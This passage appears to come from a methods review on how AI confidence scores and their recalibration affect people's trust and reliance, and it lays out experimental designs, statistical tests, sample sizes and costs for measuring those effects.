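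The teams had good reason to ignore the scores. When people and AI systems disagreed, choosing by confidence was hardly better than chance. Different developers had built the systems, so 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. On one question, the system with the wrong answer had a confidence score of 93% and the one with the right answer had 87%. Over the tournament, teams became much better at choosing between two systems that disagreed, so they evidently learned something from experience that they didn't get from the scores.

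An AI system's agreement could also mislead a team. When one system repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch in 20 of 31 cases. The study can't show how teams would have used calibrated scores, because the researchers didn't vary confidence at random, and a system that stated high confidence may also have given better explanations.

### Why the results differ

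Stated certainty strongly affected the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study but had little effect on the quiz teams. The readers mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers, and the published procedure has no mention of feedback. The quiz players were experts who could compare two systems and repeatedly saw how well both performed.

The measures also differ. The readers estimated how likely an answer was to be right, which is what the wording conveyed, while the teams had to choose an answer. Rechkemmer and Yin found the same contrast within one experiment, where higher confidence changed people's beliefs about the predictions but not how often they followed them.

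Wording affects people's choices when they have little other information. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a geography question and only the beginning of a response, such as "It is most likely". They chose between using the response and looking up the answer later. In every language tested, they relied more on responses worded with strong confidence than on those worded with weak or moderate confidence.

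In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tone by changing only words such as "might" and "definitely" in a model's reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 people saw one example. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone lowered their odds of reporting an error in the reasoning by about 39%, but it hardly changed their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system. Their trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the verdict. The 39% figure is an average that includes examples without errors, so people may have objected less whether or not the reasoning was flawed.

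*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered medical questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. Showing people a single uncertainty score for the model's whole answer made them less sure of their own answers but didn't make them agree with the model more often. Marking uncertain words increased agreement, and scores for each step of the reasoning made people check outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so format may not be the only cause of the differences in their effects.

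Only a general warning clearly changed trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using language models for health information lowered people's trust in the models. Their confidence in deciding when to use one barely changed (3.85 on a five-point scale with a message, 3.97 without). Because such a warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, it can lower trust in the model but can't help people decide which answers to reject.

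## Experiments that would test both effects directly

Testing the effect on accuracy requires only stored predictions and their true labels, while testing the effect on trust requires about a thousand people. Recalibrating an overconfident classifier makes its confidence scores both lower and better calibrated, so comparing responses to the old and new scores can't show which change people responded to. Also testing an underconfident classifier, whose scores rise when recalibrated, would separate the effect of better calibration from the effect of lower scores.

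### Comparing predictions before and after

The researcher freezes a trained classifier, sets aside 10,000 labelled test inputs and fits the correction on a separate calibration set. Every test input then has a predicted class from before the correction and one from after it. Suppose accuracy starts at 80% and the counts are these:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 7,870 | 130 |
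| Wrong before | 170 | 1,830 |

The correction gained 170 right predictions and lost 130, so accuracy rose by 40 in 10,000, or 0.4 percentage points. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. It uses only the 300 inputs that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the correction made no difference to accuracy overall, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With $b = 170$ and $c = 130$, the test statistic is

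$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{40^2}{300} = 5.33,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.06 to 0.74 points. A test that treated the two versions as if they had classified different inputs would give a p-value of about 0.48, because it ignores how closely their results agree. When there are only a couple of dozen changes, the researcher should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead of using the formula.

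A test set of 10,000 inputs is barely large enough to detect the difference in the example. If the true rates of the two kinds of change were 1.7% and 1.3%, a test set of this size would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about 64% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 440 changes, or about 14,600 inputs.

If the classifier has more than two classes, some of the 1,830 inputs that stayed wrong may have moved from one wrong class to another. These moves don't affect accuracy or the test, but they change the advice users get, and some wrong answers do more harm than others. The researcher should publish every changed prediction with its old class, new class and true class. Readers could also use this list to see whether most of the changes came from near-ties or from a single class that the classifier had predicted too often.

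The comparison should include temperature scaling as a check on the software. Temperature scaling doesn't change which class scores highest, so any change in accuracy points to a bug or to a tie that rounding created.

### Varying the calibration set and the number of classes

McNemar's test treats the fitted correction as fixed, but a different calibration set would have produced a different correction. The researcher should therefore draw many calibration sets of each size (for example, 50), refit every method on each and report how much the results vary. If the average gain is 0.4 points and the standard deviation between calibration sets is 0.6, someone with one calibration set has about a one-in-four chance of losing accuracy. The researcher should not pool the counts from the 50 results into one McNemar's test, because the results share the same test inputs.

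Calibration sets of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples would cover most practical cases. To vary the number of classes without changing the kind of input, the researcher can start from a collection with 1,000 classes, keep 2, 10 or 100 of them at random, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The number of examples per class probably matters more than the total. A calibration set of 1,000 examples has 100 per class when there are 10 classes but only one per class when there are 1,000.

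Five sizes, four numbers of classes and six methods make 120 comparisons, of which about six would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The researcher should name the main comparison in advance and use the others only to describe where accuracy rises and falls.

These measurements cover only the effect of the correction. A practitioner may also want to know whether the calibration data would have been more useful for training. Testing this requires one more classifier, trained on the original training data and the calibration set together, and tested on the same 10,000 inputs.

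### Changing only the number that people see

In the trust experiment, all participants see the same cases and predictions, and only the confidence differs. A two-class task works best because temperature scaling then preserves the order of the cases by confidence as well as the predicted classes.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* comes closest to this design, but it measured what people learned from the classifier, not how much they trusted it. Its classifier was also underconfident, so recalibration only raised its confidence scores.

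In the photograph experiments that Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, the level of the confidence numbers and their fit to the system's accuracy changed together, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

Crossing the two kinds of display with two kinds of classifier solves this. The table shows one such design, with a classifier that is right 75% of the time. Its calibrated confidence takes four values, each for a quarter of the cases. Doubling the log odds makes the classifier overconfident, and halving them makes it underconfident. Temperature scaling, fitted in the usual way, then returns both versions to the calibrated values.

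| Share of predictions that are right | Overconfident, raw | Underconfident, raw | Either, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 55% | 60% |
| 70% | 84% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 94% | 67% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 75% | 90% |
| Average | 87% | 64% | 75% |

Recalibration lowers the overconfident classifier's average confidence by about 12 points, raises the underconfident one's by about 11, and removes nearly all of the calibration error in both. If users' trust depends on how high the confidence is, recalibration should lower trust in the overconfident classifier and raise it in the underconfident one. If trust depends on how closely the confidence matches the classifier's accuracy, recalibration should raise it in both.

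The next table gives each hypothesis's prediction for the four cells, in standard deviations of trust relative to the recalibrated display. The predictions are based on an assumed effect of 0.2 standard deviations for each influence, where it exists.

| Trust depends on | Overconfident, raw | Overconfident, recalibrated | Underconfident, raw | Underconfident, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
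| Fit only | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Level and fit | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, recalibrating the overconfident classifier does not change trust, because the trust lost from showing lower confidence cancels the trust gained from showing better-calibrated confidence. An experiment with only an overconfident classifier could not distinguish this case from the one in the last row. A similar cancellation could explain why Nizri and colleagues found no difference in trust between the raw and recalibrated displays, although their small groups would be enough to explain this.

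Let $d_o$ be the change in trust from recalibrating the overconfident classifier and $d_u$ the change from recalibrating the underconfident one. The two effects are then

$$\text{fit} = \frac{d_o + d_u}{2}, \qquad \text{level} = \frac{d_u - d_o}{2}.$$

These formulas assume that overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size are equally damaging. If people mind overconfidence more, the first formula still gives the average effect of better fit, but the second understates the effect of the level.

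Because both versions come from one classifier, the two recalibrated cells show identical numbers, and any difference between them is chance. Two independently trained classifiers would be more realistic, but they would make different mistakes and differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) illustrate the problem in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* with a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who correctly says 0% or 100% on 99% of days. For every decision, this forecaster is at least as useful as a perfectly calibrated one who always gives the base rate.

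### Choosing the cases

Participants should see the same cases in every arm. Ventura and colleagues gave each person one of five sets of skin lesions, and the set explained much more of the variation in the results than what they told people about the system. In the trust experiment, the researcher could prepare 25 sets of 120 cases and give each set to seven people in each arm, for a total of 175 people per arm. A set that happens to be hard would then affect every arm equally.

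The selected cases must preserve the classifier's share of right predictions at every level of confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixed the system's accuracy at 60% by using six puzzles it got right and four it got wrong. This works for comparing explanations, but selecting on correctness can spoil a calibration experiment. A classifier that states 90% and is normally right 90% of the time becomes overconfident on a set where it is right only 60% of the time. Each block of 40 cases should therefore include ten at each of the four calibrated values (60%, 70%, 80% and 90%), with six, seven, eight and nine right predictions respectively.

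### Arms with no confidence and with shuffled confidence

A fifth arm shows only the predicted class. A developer who has no data for recalibration can compare its results with those of the raw displays to learn whether hiding a miscalibrated confidence score is better than showing it.

In a sixth arm, the researcher shuffles the recalibrated numbers at random among the cases. The average still matches the accuracy of 75%, but predictions shown at 90% are no more likely to be right than those shown at 60%. The calibration error is 10 points, close to that of the raw displays, and the AUC drops from 0.67 to 0.5. If people do as well with shuffled numbers as with recalibrated ones, they aren't using the confidence to decide which predictions to follow. The random version that Nizri and colleagues used can't show this, because random outcomes made both its forecasts and its confidence useless,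 while shuffling affects only the confidence.

### Measuring trust and reliance

The experiment should measure trust with a tested questionnaire, such as the Trust in AI Scale that Ventura and colleagues used, which covers the system's perceived ability and integrity, among other things. Participants would complete it after the instructions and again after 80 and 120 cases. Asking them how many of the last 40 predictions were right would help to show whether trust scores reflect more than perceived accuracy. Another question should ask whether the system's confidence was too high, too low or about right, because people who don't notice that it is miscalibrated are unlikely to trust it less for that reason. In Li, Yang and colleagues' first experiment, only 26% of participants with the overconfident system recognised that it was overconfident.

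Experiments should measure reliance by having participants answer both before and after seeing the classifier's advice, a design that Villavicencio and colleagues describe as widely used for studying trust. The measure of reliance is how often people switch to the classifier's answer when it differs from their first one. Answering first may make people rely on the advice less, so the results may understate reliance in products that show the prediction straight away.

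Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing both how often people agree with right predictions and how often they reject wrong ones and find the right answer. Cohen and colleagues report both. On visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a language model's explanations. With 20 people per arm, even the differences among all four kinds of support fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The agreement figure also includes people who had the right answer anyway, so the trust experiment should count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the prediction.

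### The ideal user of the same information

Counting right and wrong advice has a deeper weakness, because it faults people for following a prediction that turns out wrong, even if the prediction had a 90% chance of being right and following it was a good decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can also contradict itself. A group that does worse than the system alone seems to rely on the system too little, yet most of the group's errors may come from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on the system too much.

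They compare people with an ideal user who has the same information and knows what it implies. The comparison uses four average payoffs:

- $R_\varnothing$, the baseline, is the payoff from always following the system or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is better.
- $R$, the benchmark, is the payoff of an ideal user who chooses between the two answers case by case.
- $B$ is the payoff that participants actually achieve.
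- $R^m$ is the payoff of an ideal user who must follow the system in the same share of disagreements as the participants do, but picks the best ones.

The gap $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$ is the most that combining the two sources can add. Participants' shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}.$$

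Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose participants in the trust experiment are right 75% of the time on every kind of case, and their errors are unrelated to the classifier's. A participant who always follows the classifier, or never does, gets 30 of the 40 answers right. The ideal user follows it only when its true chance of being right is 80% or 90%, and gets 32 right. The next table shows the results for a user who believes every number the classifier shows and follows it whenever that number is above 75%.

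| Display | Disagreements in which the user switches | Right out of 40 | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated | 43% | 32 | 0% | 0% |
| Overconfident, raw | 70% | 31.5 | 25% | 0% |
| Underconfident, raw | 0% | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Shuffled | 50% | 30 | 6% | 94% |

The last row uses the same benchmark as the others for comparison, although no ideal user could get more than 30 from shuffled numbers. For this literal-minded user, wrong levels cause only reliance loss, which temperature scaling can repair. Temperature scaling may have limited value in practice, however, because reliance loss can be small. When Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used law school admission test questions, they found that people relied on the system too much but lost very little by it, and that most of their shortfall was discrimination loss.

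Researchers should do the same calculation before recruiting participants. In an experiment with hotel reviews, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that the system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from combining the system's judgments with the participants'. A pilot with 30 or 40 people would show whether the chosen task has the same problem.

Even in the example, the overconfident display reduces right answers by only 0.5 in 40, which is hard to detect. A different decision can make the display's effect larger. Feng and colleagues compare predictors by the payoff of someone who takes the probabilities at face value, and look for the decision in which the difference is largest. Participants could choose between a sure 8 cents and 10 cents if the classifier is right. With the recalibrated display, a user who takes the probabilities at face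 value earns 10 cents more over 40 cases than by always taking the sure amount. Either raw display removes this gain. The overconfident one leads the user to bet on predictions with a 70% chance of being right, and the underconfident one never shows more than 80%, so the user has no reason to bet. This version also doesn't depend on how good participants are at the task.

Participants may fall short of the best possible decisions through no fault of their own. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can attribute a loss to bias only if participants had the information needed to work out the best decision. Of 39 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour, only 10 met this condition. Participants who see a raw confidence score of 94% and get no feedback can't know that it corresponds to 80%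 accuracy, so their loss measures the harm done by the display. Measuring how well people correct for an inflated score requires participants who had a chance to learn that it was inflated.

### Sample sizes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two arms at the 5% level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people.

| Difference in standard deviations | People per arm | Six arms |
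|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 378 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 1,050 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 2,340 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 9,420 |

In Li, Yang and colleagues' first experiment, trust in the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.8 on a seven-point scale, so 0.3 standard deviations is a little under a quarter of a point. Few developers would care about a much smaller change. Participants' switching rates differed by about 0.6 standard deviations between the calibrated and overconfident systems. A study with 175 people per arm would detect a difference that large almost every time, so the trust measure determines how many participants are needed.

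The crossed design can also detect a smaller effect of fit than the table suggests. Its estimate averages two comparisons, so with 175 people per arm it can detect an effect of 0.21 standard deviations instead of 0.3. Researchers can also measure people's general tendency to trust AI before the experiment. If that measure has a correlation of 0.5 with the final trust score, adjusting for it reduces the required number of people by a quarter.

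The researcher should recruit more people than the table lists, since some will fail attention checks. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* lost 27 of 327 participants this way. At that rate, recruiting 191 people would leave 175.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

An equivalence test can show that recalibration has a negligible effect on trust, whereas a p-value above 0.05 is not enough to show this. The researcher first sets the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say 0.2 standard deviations, and concludes that the effect is negligible only if the entire 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

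With 175 people per arm, the interval for a simple comparison extends about 0.18 either way, so a measured difference of zero would establish equivalence at a limit of 0.2, but one of 0.05 would not. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 430 people per arm for a limit of 0.2 and 190 for a limit of 0.3. For the effect of fit in the crossed design, 215 per arm are enough for the same chance at the 0.2 limit. With 30 people per arm, as in Nizri and colleagues' rain task, no result could have established equivalence at either limit.

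A large sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant, so both tests can succeed. For example, a difference of 0.1 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.18 is significant but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

### Repeated answers from the same person

If participants are right 75% of the time, each will disagree with the classifier on about 45 of the 120 cases, so an arm of 175 people produces almost 7,900 chances to switch. Treating these as independent would make the results look far too certain, because some people switch readily and others hardly ever do. If two answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 7,900 provide only as much information as about 1,460 independent ones.

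A mixed-effects model allows for this. For person $i$ and case $j$, it can take the form

$$\log\frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{switch}_{ij})}{1 - \mathbb{P}(\text{switch}_{ij})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R_i + \beta_2 U_i + \beta_3 R_i U_i + p_i + q_j,$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a recalibrated display and 0 for a raw one, and $U_i$ is 1 for the underconfident classifier and 0 for the overconfident one. The term $p_i$ captures how readily the person switches, and $q_j$ how tempting the prediction is in that case. The effect of fit is then $\beta_1 + \beta_3/2$, and that of level is $\beta_3/2$, both in log odds. The effect of the display may itself differ between cases, and the model should include that variation too, as the accuracy model in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* did. Otherwise the conclusions apply only to the cases in the experiment. The uncertainty in reliance and discrimination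 loss can come from recalculating them on random resamples, provided that each resample draws whole participants and not single answers.

### Feedback, and a switch halfway through

The effect of recalibration probably depends on whether people learn how the predictions turned out. Without feedback, participants can see how high the probabilities are but have little evidence of how well they match outcomes, so the height should matter more. With feedback, someone who discovers that the raw probabilities are wrong may trust the system less while learning to use it better.

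Running every arm with and without feedback doubles the study to 12 arms and about 2,100 people. That is enough to measure the effect of recalibration with feedback and without it, but not to compare the two effects precisely. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between them would take about 350 people per arm.

Changing the display partway through would test what happens when a developer recalibrates a system that people already use. After 80 cases, half of each raw group would start to see recalibrated numbers and the other half would keep seeing raw ones. If users had learned to discount the overconfident numbers, those who switched should rely on the classifier less over the last 40 cases than people who saw recalibrated numbers from the start. Telling a random half of those who switched about the change would show whether an announcement prevents this lower reliance.

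Participants can unlearn a correction only if they have learned one, and 80 cases may be too few to learn it. By then, participants with feedback have seen 60 right predictions, compared with the roughly 69 they would expect from the overconfident numbers. Li and Steyvers's participants learned faster, but each trial gave them much stronger evidence. The researcher can check for learning by comparing the first and second blocks of 40 cases. The comparison after the switch will be less precise than the main one, because with 87 people in each half of an arm it can detect only differences of about 0.42 standard deviations or more.

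### Corrections that also change predictions

The existing trust experiment uses temperature scaling, which leaves predictions unchanged, but practitioners often use methods that change some of them. To separate the two effects, a researcher can show users the output of one classifier in three arms, with no correction, with temperature scaling, and with a correction that changes both predictions and confidence. The difference between the first two arms is the effect of the displayed confidence alone. The difference between the last two comes from the changed predictions and the confidence that goes with them.

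This doesn't completely isolate the effect of accuracy, because when both versions are calibrated, the more accurate one has higher confidence on average. To isolate it, the experiment needs two more arms without confidence scores, one showing the old predictions and the other showing the new ones. If people still trust the new predictions more, the gain comes from accuracy.

Prompted language models with a strong label bias would suit this part better than a classifier that needs only an ordinary correction, because correcting the bias can raise their accuracy by ten points or more. The ordinary correction in the McNemar example changed 3% of the outcomes. That is three or four cases out of 120, with a net gain of half a right answer per person, and no affordable sample would be large enough to show its effect on trust. Filling the experiment with cases that the correction changes would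 exaggerate the effect and upset the calibration.

### Cost and realism

Participants in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* made 380 judgements in a median of 48 minutes. At a similar pace, 120 cases with two answers each and three short questionnaires should take about half an hour. At $12 an hour plus an average bonus of $2, each person would cost $8 before the recruitment platform's fees. The six arms would cost $8,400 with 175 people in each, or about $18,700 with 390. Adding feedback as a factor would double either figure. Nizri and colleagues paid $1 for a rain task that took almost 20 minutes, but such a low rate may attract less careful work.

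Paying participants for right answers doesn't make an experiment realistic. With a bonus of 2 cents per right answer, participants would gain only about 12 cents over the whole session from using the confidence scores perfectly. Paid volunteers also know that they are taking part in a study and will never use the system again. Experts may respond differently as well, like the quiz players Gor and colleagues observed, who mostly ignored the confidence scores.

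A field trial can overcome some of these limits. A company or hospital that already shows raw confidence scores could switch all its users to recalibrated numbers in random order over several months, using those still waiting as the comparison group. The software would record how often users override a prediction, and researchers would check those overrides against the true outcomes. New users need a separate analysis, because long-standing users may have adapted to the old numbers.

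Randomising users instead of cases prevents one person from seeing two scales at once, but it makes the trial less informative than its number of cases suggests. Suppose 40 clinicians handle 100 cases each, and decisions by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.05. The 4,000 decisions then provide about as much information as 670 independent ones, enough to detect a difference in reliance of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Trust is measured per clinician, and with only 20 clinicians in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Colleagues who compare screens would make differences between the groups even harder to detect.

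The display can also affect which outcomes experimenters observe. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so a display that makes staff reject more applications also leaves more of the classifier's mistakes undetected. Experimenters could have an independent expert review a random sample of all cases, including the rejected ones, or choose a task where the outcome always becomes known, such as forecasting next week's demand for hospital beds.
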